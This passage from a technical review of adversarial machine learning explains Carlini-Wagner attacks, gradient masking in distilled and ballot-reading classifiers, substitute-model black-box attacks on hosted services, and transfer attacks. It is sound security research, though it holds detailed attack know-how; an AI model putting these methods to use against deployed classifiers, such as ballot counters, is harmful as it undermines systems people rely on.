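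The logit margin f6 did best overall, though f5 and f7 came within about 3% of it. The objective labelled cross-entropy, f1, always succeeded but needed 25% larger changes. The distances in this comparison are roughly the squares of those the paper reports elsewhere for its L2 attack on MNIST, so they are useful mainly for ranking the objectives.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of f1 and f4 to the lack of a single suitable value of c. The search leaves the original image only if c times the gradient of f outweighs the pull of the distance term, so c must exceed the inverse of the gradient of f. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A search with f1 therefore needs c to be about a million at the start, although 2 would be enough at the end. With c fixed at a million, the penalty soon outweighs the distance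 by a factor of around 500,000, and the optimiser moves rapidly towards the target with almost no limit on distance. The logits change at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c can balance the two terms of a margin objective throughout the search.

This reasoning is sound for f4 but does not fit the targeted cross-entropy loss. As on the distilled networks, the gradient of that loss at the logits is largest when the network is certain of another class y, with entries of 1 for y and −1 for the target t. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, prove the corresponding result for pixels, that far from the target the gradient approaches ∇Zᵧ − ∇Zₜ, which is also the gradient of a logit margin. When the two classes each have probability 0.5, the entries at the logits have only halved. A gradient that grows from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ suggests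 an objective that depends on the target's probability, as f4 does, or the untargeted cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is proportional to 1 − Fᵧ.

The first version of the paper gave a different reason for the weakness of its untargeted f1. That objective has no lower limit, so after the image has changed class, the optimiser can keep lowering f1 by moving further from the original. The result is a distant image that the network misclassifies very confidently. The max(·, 0) in f6 sets a lower limit of zero, and once the objective reaches it, moving further away can't lower it.

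f5 becomes the targeted cross-entropy loss once its sign is corrected, and its good result suggests that cross-entropy works nearly as well as the margin for targeted attacks on an ordinary network. The margin's advantage is much larger when the softmax has saturated and the attack is untargeted, or when the software rounds the target's probability to zero before taking its logarithm.

### A zero gradient and a useful one

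For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs and three classes has logits Z₁ = 500x₁, Z₂ = 500x₂ and Z₃ = 50. The input x = (0.6, 0.2) gives logits of 300, 100 and 50, and the first class is correct. The probabilities of the other classes are exp(−200) and exp(−250), or about 10⁻⁸⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic both round to zero, and the first probability becomes exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is therefore (1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0). The input gradient is also zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged for any budget.

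An untargeted margin objective raises the largest wrong logit minus the correct one:

Z₂ − Z₁ = 500x₂ − 500x₁

Its input gradient is (−500, 500). One signed step of 0.25 leads to (0.35, 0.45), where the logits are 175, 225 and 50, so the classifier outputs the second class. This adversarial example was always within the budget, and whether a gradient attack found it depended only on the objective.

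The two kinds of objective are closely related. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that the margin combines the untargeted and the targeted cross-entropy objectives. Written out:

J(x, y) − J(x, t) = (−Zᵧ + log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)) − (−Zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)) = Zₜ − Zᵧ

The term containing the exponentials cancels, so an attack that computes Zₜ − Zᵧ directly avoids the underflow that the exponentials can cause.

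### The L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner built their main attack on f6. The attack must keep every pixel between 0 and 1, and two of the three methods they tried for this use clipping. The first clips the pixels after each step, which disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The second clips them only inside f. A pixel that has moved far beyond its limit then has a derivative of zero, so the optimiser has no gradient to bring it back.

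The final attack uses the third way, which replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable w:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always gives a legal pixel: w = 0 gives 0.5, and w = 2 gives 0.98. Adam can change w freely. The full attack is:

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

with f(x′) = max(Z* − Zₜ, −κ)

A binary search looks for the smallest c that produces the target label. In the paper's tests, this c gave a distance within 5% of the shortest found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also restart from random points no further from the original than the closest adversarial example so far. These restarts shortened the distances by 12% on average.

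A valid image has only 256 brightness levels, and the attack's changes are so small that rounding to the nearest level can undo them. If that happens, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the example works again. The reported success rates include this step.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 0, the two need only be equal, while κ = 20 requires the target to lead by 20, which requires a larger change to the input. A larger κ makes it more likely that an example will also fool a different network.

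A cross-entropy attack is less suited to producing such confident examples, because its gradient shrinks toward zero as the target class's probability approaches 1. Ozbulak and colleagues state that the gradient approaches zero for every image whose target class has a probability of at least 0.9. This is too broad, because at 0.9 the gradient with respect to the target's logit is still −0.1.

### The L0 and L∞ attacks

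The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner used their L2 attack as a building block for the L0 norm:

1. Run the L2 attack with all pixels free to change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at the result, to estimate how much the pixel contributed to lowering f.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeat until it fails.

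The attack returns the last successful image. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding them. It selects pixels by predicting which will be useful, whereas the new attack uses a working adversarial example to identify which altered pixels are hardly needed.

For the L∞ norm, minimising the largest change directly works badly because the search swings back and forth between pixels. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the norm penalises only the first, so the next step reduces that one and may let the second grow to 0.51. The attack instead penalises every change by the amount by which it exceeds a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all changes fall below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues, stopping when it can no longer keep every change below τ.

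### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

All three attacks reached the target class for every image on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ordinary networks, the improvement over earlier attacks depended on the norm. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the L2 attack needed a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for an untargeted DeepFool attack. With random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better version of JSMA. In the L∞ norm, FGSM reached a random target on 42% of MNIST images. Its iterative version always succeeded and needed only slightly larger changes than the new attack, 0.19 compared with 0.16.

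Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one brightness level, or about 0.004. Their average change was this small only for untargeted attacks. It was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class, or between one and a half and three levels, which is still invisible.

They then rebuilt defensive distillation at T = 100 and ran the same attacks. The table gives mean distances for random targets:

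| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The success rate was 100% in every case. The paper's conclusion that distillation had "added almost no value" understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances grew by about 80%. The gain is still negligible in absolute terms, because an L2 distance of 0.60 spread over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of 0.011 per number, or just under three brightness levels.

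Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the mean distance found by the L2 attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. At least on MNIST, then, the high temperature does not explain the slightly larger distances on distilled networks.

L-BFGS, an older attack, had failed on distilled networks, but it worked once Carlini and Wagner replaced its objective with their logit-based one and kept the same optimiser.

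### Removing the scale of the logits

The margin is still sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by a constant multiplies the gradient of the margin too, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme constant could again mask the gradient. In 2020 they proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, as part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for testing defences:

DLR(x, y) = −(Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

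Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack raises this value, which lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the label changes. Scaling the logits does not change the value, because the scaling constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to every logit does not change it either.

In the example with logits of 300, 100 and 50, the DLR is −200/250 = −0.8. Dividing all the logits by 100 gives −2/2.5, which is also −0.8. In both cases the input gradient is (−0.4, 2), which has the same signs as the gradient of the plain margin.

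A targeted version has Zᵧ − Zₜ in the numerator and Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2 in the denominator, so it needs at least four classes. AutoAttack runs it against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, using a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from removing the softmax. Removing the effect of the logits' scale added less than one percentage point on average, and that benefit was concentrated in a few models. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

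Attacks using the cross-entropy loss could fail completely. One CIFAR-10 network, from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under targeted DLR. Untargeted DLR had already reduced its accuracy to 0.49%, so most of the drop came from changing the loss rather than from using several targets. The targets mattered more for some other defences. One model's accuracy fell from 49.40% under untargeted DLR to 37.54% under the targeted version.

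On each of nine randomised defences, the cross-entropy attack found slightly more errors than the DLR attack. Croce and Hein explain that the cross-entropy attack keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class, which helps when random noise could otherwise restore the right label. No choice of loss makes a gradient attack reliable against a classifier whose output jumps as the input changes. On one such defence, targeted DLR left 32.34% accuracy, and an attack that uses no gradients reduced it to 20.44%.

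Later papers disagree about whether and how to scale the margin. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes DLR's scaling as heuristic and returns to the unscaled difference Zₜ − Zᵧ for each target. It argues that a model is robust on an image exactly when the correct class's logit remains the largest everywhere within the budget, so an attack should look for the point with the smallest margin. This justifies the goal but does not show that following the margin's gradient is the best way to reach it. Yu and colleagues object that the margin and DLR use only two to four of the logits, whereas their rescaled cross-entropy loss uses all of them.

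*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* returns to a margin between probabilities, similar to the f2 objective that failed on more than half of the MNIST images in 2016. Such a margin can work now, probably because networks trained on adversarial examples tend to be less confident, so their softmax is further from saturation.

Researchers still use the original margin to check new defences. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tests a defence for models that process both images and text. Under a margin attack with an L∞ budget of 1/255, the defence had the highest robust accuracy on all eight image datasets, on average 10 points above the strongest alternative.

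### Ballot classifiers with gradients of zero

Networks can also lose their gradients without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In their scenario, a dishonest printing company adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the counting machine reads it as a vote. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 42,679 images of clearly filled or empty bubbles, and again on a larger set that added 423,703 artificial borderline marks.

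Standard attacks failed on the convolutional networks. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles and recorded whether every entry of the gradient was zero. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, the gradient was all zeros at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a small three-layer network, it was all zeros for all 500 filled bubbles. A linear classifier never had an all-zero gradient.

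The task is so easy that ordinary training can push the logits very far apart. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a filled mark with logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The second probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which they treat as zero. 32-bit arithmetic can just about store a number this small, so the exact zero probably depends on software or hardware that rounds the smallest numbers to zero. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave a second probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient did not vanish.

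DLR could not be applied as it stood, because a classifier with two classes has no third-largest logit. Putting the second-largest in its place would not help either, since the ratio would then be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator, which leaves the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's margin without κ. This gives up the protection against rescaling, but the attack worked anyway. The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-20 under each loss, with L∞ budgets in brightness levels:

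| Training images | Loss | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | logit margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| With borderline marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255 levels lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so no classifier can be robust to it, and any accuracy left at that budget means the attack has failed. The second network's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack also rises between 4 and 16 levels, although a larger budget can only help an attacker who searches properly. The network trained on clear bubbles appeared to resist small changes, since even the margin attack found almost no adversarial examples at 16 levels. Zero gradients hid its weakness to larger changes, but they only partly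 explain its high scores.

Printing and scanning weakened the attacks. In models trained with borderline marks, changes of 16 levels to empty bubbles fooled the linear classifier every time and one of the two transformer networks on 86% of the images. ResNet-20 still classified 96.2% of the images correctly.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers. Milder forms had appeared earlier, in the few near-zero gradients of Papernot and colleagues' undistilled network and in the failures of the objectives f2 to f4 on an ordinary MNIST network.

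## Substitute models and the definition of gradient masking

An attacker needs the defended network's weights to rescale the logits or change the attack objective. The attacker can instead use the gradients of another network. In February 2016, five months before Carlini and Wagner first attacked distillation, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) described how to do this against a target that returns only a label for each input.

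Earlier attacks without access to the weights had trained a second model on separately collected labelled data, which can require tens of thousands of images for a modern classifier. The new attack started with about a hundred images and had the target label the rest. It relied on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

### Training the substitute

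The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small starting set. Ten images of each digit are enough for handwritten digits, and they need not come from the target's training data.
2. Send every image to the target and record the label it returns.
3. Train a substitute model on these images and labels. The attacker chooses the architecture, such as a convolutional network for images.
4. Make one new image from each image in the set, using a method called Jacobian-based augmentation, and add the new images to the set.
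5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, training the substitute from scratch each time.
6. Run FGSM on the finished substitute, whose weights the attacker knows, and send the results to the target.

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If F is the substitute and c is the label that the target gave to x, the new image in step 4 is:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)_c)

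The experiments mostly used λ = 0.1. Suppose the substitute is the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2), and the target labels x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) as "yes". The substitute's probability of "yes" rises fastest in the direction of the signs (+, −, +, −), so the new input is (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The attacker gets the target's label for this input and learns how the target behaves in a direction to which the substitute is sensitive.

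Choosing inputs this way saves queries, since an attacker cannot query the target on all 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST images. When Papernot and colleagues chose inputs with Gaussian noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The researchers suspect that the noise was too unlike real inputs.

The formula is meant to help the substitute copy the target's class boundaries, but a positive λ moves each image to where the substitute is more confident of the label, and so usually away from the substitute's own boundary. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (May 2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tried reversing the sign of λ every three rounds. After nine rounds, a substitute network agreed with a target network on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% when the sign stayed fixed. The reversed steps probably helped by producing images closer to the boundary.

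The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 102,400 after ten rounds. To limit this growth, the May paper adds a fixed number of images per round after the first few, derived from a random selection of the existing ones. With 400 new images per round after the third, ten rounds take 100 · 2³ + 400 · 7 = 3,600 queries. In the same comparison, this lowered the agreement to 82.90%, still higher than with the original method.

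### Attacks on three hosted models

MetaMind, Amazon and Google each ran a service that trained a classifier on data uploaded by a customer. The researchers uploaded MNIST images and let each service train a model, whose weights they could not see. They therefore attacked digit classifiers made for their own accounts and not the companies' own products. The table gives the results for FGSM with ε = 0.3:

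| Service | Target's accuracy on ordinary images | Substitute | Queries | Adversarial examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | convolutional network | 6,400 | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |

*Transferability in Machine Learning* first reported the Amazon and Google results, and a later version of the black-box paper repeats them. The Amazon target was easy to attack. After the attack, the researchers found in Amazon's documentation that the service trained a multinomial logistic regression, which applies a softmax to linear logits. The substitute was the same kind of model, and FGSM is most effective against linear models. Google did not disclose its method.

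MetaMind's model misclassified 14.86% of the adversarial examples at a perturbation size of ε = 0.1 and 50.28% at ε = 0.2, so the attack needed fairly large changes to succeed reliably.

The attack did not need an accurate substitute. For the first version of the paper, the researchers also trained a substitute starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. It classified fewer than half of the MNIST test images correctly, but 83.08% of the adversarial examples it produced at ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's model. However, it produced adversarial examples from only 54.04% of the test images, compared with 85.04% for the substitute that started from MNIST images.

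### How the term entered the literature

The February 2016 versions of the black-box paper do not discuss gradient masking. The second of them puts defences outside its scope, but mentions adversarial training, penalties on the Jacobian and distillation as earlier proposals and says that they apply to this kind of attack too. The November 2016 revision introduced the term "gradient masking" and reports instead that the attack gets past defences that had made adversarial examples harder to find. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security dated 11 November, already credits the black-box paper with the term.

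The paper applies the term to defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier used in place of a neural network. This classifier gives an input the label of the closest training image. Moving the input slightly almost never changes which image is closest, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. An attacker can't use this gradient to construct an adversarial example, but examples that fool a smooth version of the same classifier often fool the original too.

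*Transferability in Machine Learning* gives a formula for the smooth version, in which every training image z votes for its own class with a weight that falls with distance:

F(x)ᵢ = Σ exp(−‖z − x‖₂²) over all z in class i, divided by Σ exp(−‖z − x‖₂²) over all z

Suppose images have a single pixel and there are two training images, 0 in class A and 1 in class B. The nearest-neighbour classifier puts x = 0.3 in class A, and its output has a slope of zero there. The smooth version gives class B a probability of 0.40 at the same point, with a slope of 0.48. An attacker who follows this slope to x = 0.55 reaches an input that the smooth version puts in class B. The original classifier also puts it in class B, because 0.55 is closer to 1 than to 0.

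The second February version tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, using a neural network as the substitute. The classifier misclassified only 27.3% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.25 and 56.7% at ε = 0.5. These rates do not show that the classifier is robust. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey, so adversarial examples that the substitute attack did not find must have existed for most of the images on which it failed.

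### A flat curve and a sloping one

The November survey illustrates masking with a model that has only one input. On a graph of the model's output against its input, a training point lies to the left of the boundary where the class changes. The defended model's curve is flat around the training point and then rises steeply at the boundary. An attacker who measures the slope at the training point gets zero and does not know which way to move.

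The substitute's curve changes class in about the same place as the defended model's, but slopes upwards from the training point. The attacker follows this slope to the right until the substitute's label changes, then tries the same input on the defended model. If the two boundaries are close enough, the input is past both. The defence has flattened the defended model's curve near the training point without moving the boundary, whereas a robust model's boundary would be further away.

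With only one input variable, the attacker could try both directions without the gradient. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an FGSM step has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sign combinations, which makes losing the gradient a much greater obstacle.

Papernot and colleagues conclude in the survey that a transfer attack can evade any defence that interferes with the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's wrong predictions. This is too strong as a general rule. The graph shows why the adversarial examples remain, but whether an attacker can find them with a particular substitute depends on how closely the substitute's boundary follows the target's. The nearest-neighbour experiment shows that the attack can miss many of them.

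### Tests on distilled and adversarially trained networks

The later versions of the black-box paper apply the attack to the two most successful defences of the time, starting with defensive distillation. FGSM run directly on a distilled MNIST network rarely succeeded, as Papernot and McDaniel had reported in July, but FGSM examples made on a substitute succeeded whatever temperature the target was trained at. The substitute learns from the target's labels, which do not reflect the enlarged logits that make the target's gradients vanish. The result agrees with Carlini and Wagner's, but this attacker needs neither the weights nor the temperature.

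The other defence was adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during its own training. The researchers had tried a rough version on Google's service in May. They added a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training images and had the service train a new model. A new substitute then produced examples that this model misclassified 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% of the time after six. Full adversarial training instead makes fresh examples against the current state of the network, which the service did not allow. Papernot and colleagues therefore trained their own target networks on MNIST and generated new FGSM examples throughout. They compared FGSM run directly on the target with FGSM run on a substitute:

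| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of direct attack | Success of substitute attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |

An attacker who has the target's weights knows more than one who has only a substitute model, so a good direct attack should succeed at least as often as a substitute attack. On the first network, the substitute attack succeeded almost four times as often as the direct one. The direct attack had therefore missed adversarial examples on at least 28% of the images, and its low success rate was due more to the network's gradients than to its robustness. On the second network, both attacks nearly always failed.

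Papernot and colleagues inferred that making a model robust to very small changes in its input is gradient masking, which an attacker can evade with a substitute model. They also inferred that making the model robust to larger changes stops the substitute attack too, and they recommended this as the more promising direction for research.

The claim about very small changes holds because a gradient describes the output only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image, so a defence can flatten this neighbourhood without moving the boundary. But the first network is a poor example of this, because its training budget of 0.15 allowed changes of about 38 of 256 brightness levels per pixel, which is far from infinitesimal. The two networks were also tested differently, the first on changes twice as large as those in its training and the second on changes of the same size as in its training.

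The claim about larger changes has weaker support because it rests on the failure of two single-step attacks, which could both have missed the same adversarial examples. In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot, two of the paper's authors, wrote that models trained on single-step examples usually resist new single-step examples but usually fail against iterative attacks. They also described adversarial training and distillation as accidentally masking gradients.

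A later experiment shows that training on larger changes to images does not always prevent gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples of two sizes. The network trained at 16/255 classified 88.5% of images correctly under FGSM at the same size, compared with 71.0% of unaltered images. Under PGD at half that size, its accuracy was 0%. Of two networks trained at 8/255, one kept 27.5% accuracy under the same PGD attack and the other 0%. A network trained at 16/255 on PGD examples kept 38.0%, so the method used to make the training examples mattered more than their size. These results do not prove that the MNIST network trained at 0.3 was masking its gradients.

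The direct attack's success rate of 0.91% may also be slightly too low. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to recognise the correct label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses that label to compute the perturbation. In an MNIST network trained this way, the effect was greatest at ε = 0.3, where it affected 79 of 10,000 test images. That number is small, but it is comparable to the 91 images that would be 0.91% of 10,000.

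### Absent, tiny and misleading gradients

Researchers use "gradient masking" for three different conditions.

The gradient can be absent, as in a nearest-neighbour classifier or a decision tree. Goodfellow and Papernot imagine a network that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and now outputs only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer affects the output, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. But the network still gives every image the same label as before. An attacker needs a smooth replacement for such a model, either an approximation of the model itself or a substitute trained on its labels.

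The gradient can also be too small to use, as in distilled and saturated networks. The November survey refers mainly to this condition, since it traces the name to defences that minimise a model's derivatives during training. One of its examples is the deep contractive network, whose training loss includes a penalty on the size of the Jacobian. Rescaling the logits often recovers a gradient that has rounded to zero. A small gradient does not prove masking, however, because a robust model's output also changes slowly near an image. Gomes trained networks with a Jacobian penalty, and the one with the strongest penalty kept 10% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0% for undefended networks. The penalty therefore produced a little real robustness.

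Finally, a gradient can be large and correctly computed but point the wrong way. Gomes measured the loss at increasing distances from an image along the gradient direction. In networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply right beside the image and then fell again. The gradient describes only the initial rise, so a single long step ends where the loss is low, and an attacker has to take smaller steps or use another model's gradient. This can happen without any component that blocks gradients, so it differs from what Athalye and colleagues later named obfuscated gradients, which result from a defence's design. Gomes expected such networks to have larger gradients than usual, whereas distillation makes gradients smaller. An evaluator therefore can't rule out masking just by checking that the gradients are not close to zero.

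## How far adversarial examples transfer between models, and why

A substitute attack works only if adversarial examples made on the substitute also fool the target. Measured transfer rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the size of the change to the image and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Researchers also count transfer in different ways. Many count every altered image that the target misclassifies, including those it misclassified before the change. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts only images that the target originally classified correctly and whose altered versions fool the model they were made on.

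### Transfer between small networks

Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurements of transfer in 2013. They altered MNIST digits to fool each of six models and tested the altered digits on the other five. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons fooled a similar network with layers of 100 neurons 20.3% of the time. Examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

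Some of their other transfer rates overstate the attack's effect. One linear classifier misclassified 21.1% to 24.8% of the examples made for three neural networks, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so the attack raised its error rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

A second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Networks A and B had different layer sizes and learned from the same 30,000 digits, while network C had A's design and learned from the other 30,000. The researchers first used the smallest distortion that fooled the source, about 0.06 per pixel, and then enlarged it to 0.1 in the same direction:

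| Source → target | Training images | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | same | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | same | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | different | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | different | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | different | 8.2% | 50% |

Random noise caused an error rate below 3% at both distortion sizes, so adversarial examples transfer between networks that share no training images, though less often. The size of the distortion matters even more. The smallest successful change puts an image just past the source network's class boundary, where the target network may still give the right label. A slightly larger change in the same direction crosses both networks' boundaries.

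### Transfer to other kinds of classifier

In May 2016 Papernot and colleagues extended the MNIST measurements to classifiers that are not neural networks. They tested support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and decision trees, which classify an image by a series of yes-or-no tests on individual pixels. They also tested logistic regression, nearest neighbours, and a vote among these four models and a neural network.

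To measure transfer within a technique, they trained five models of each kind, each on a separate set of 10,000 images. To measure transfer between techniques, they trained one model of each kind on 50,000 images. The table gives the main rates. The FGSM budget was 0.3 for the first two rows and 0.25 for the other rows that used FGSM.

| Examples made for | Tested on | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
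| logistic regression | logistic regression, other training images | over 94% |
| neural network | neural network, other training images | at least 49% |
| logistic regression | support vector machine | 91.43% |
| logistic regression | decision tree | 87.42% |
| logistic regression | vote of the five models | 44.14% |
| each of the five kinds | decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| each of the five kinds | neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

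The decision tree was the easiest target, even though it has no gradient, and the neural network was the hardest. The source models are not fully comparable, however, because the attack on decision trees made changes less than a tenth as large as the other attacks did. Examples made on trees may therefore have transferred poorly for the same reason as Szegedy and colleagues' smallest distortions.

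Voting gave limited protection here, and it gave even less in an earlier test by Goodfellow and colleagues, who combined twelve MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. FGSM examples made against one network fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for examples made against all twelve together.

### Examples with a confidence margin

An attacker can use the confidence parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack to move an image well past the decision boundary. In August 2016 they trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and raised κ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose steadily until κ reached 20 and then levelled off near 100%.

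They repeated the experiment with a distilled network as the target. The examples transferred again, but the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. This fits their finding that fooling the distilled network took slightly larger changes than fooling an ordinary one. The attack has no fixed limit on distance, though, so the result does not show how many of these examples would fall within a given limit.

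Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence show that such high-confidence examples fail to transfer to it.

### ImageNet and attacks on several networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved the measurements to ImageNet and tested targeted transfer. They used 100 images that VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet all classified correctly. Untargeted examples made on one network usually fooled another, but targeted examples almost never produced the chosen label on a second network.

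The researchers reasoned that an image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. For K networks, their targeted objective is:

minimise −log(Σᵢ αᵢ · Fᵢ(x′)ₜ) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here Fᵢ(x′)ₜ is network i's probability for the target class t, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d is the distance from the original image. In the experiments the weights were equal and λ was zero, so only the size and number of the optimiser's steps limited the change. They attacked four networks together and tested the results on the fifth:

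| Attacker's goal | Source | Typical change, in brightness levels | Success on a network outside the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| any wrong label | one network | 23 | 61% to 95% |
| any wrong label | four networks | 17 | 94% to 100% |
| chosen label | one network | 23 | 0% to 4% |
| chosen label | four networks | 30 | 11% to 46% |

The targeted attack on four networks used larger changes than the attack on one, but this does not explain its advantage, since larger changes did not help the single-network attack.

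These changes are large. They are measured as a root mean square, which can't exceed the largest single change, so an L∞ budget of 16 levels would rule out most of them. Liu and colleagues could fool a single network with changes below 2 levels, but those examples transferred poorly.

The researchers also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the real content and 2% received labels close to the target. With four source networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye which labels were unrelated or close.

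The loss can be low even if an image does not fool every source network. If three of the four networks give the target label a probability of 1 and the last gives it 0, the weighted sum is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29. In the tests, individual source networks assigned the target label to between 63% and 99% of the images.

### The momentum attack

Repeated small steps fool the source network more reliably than one FGSM step, but often transfer less well. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin and colleagues) reported that transfer depends on the type of attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference as a form of overfitting. One step assumes the loss is linear and stops short of the strongest attack on the source, while many steps reach a local maximum of the loss that other networks may not share.

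Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along its sign:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

The total starts at zero. Each gradient is divided by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that a step with an unusually large gradient does not dominate the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step, and μ = 1, which weights all steps equally, worked best.

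For example, suppose the normalised gradient's entries for one pixel are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 in three successive steps. The ordinary iterative attack brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again, for a net change of one step. With μ = 1 the running total is 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.4, so the momentum attack brightens the pixel three times.

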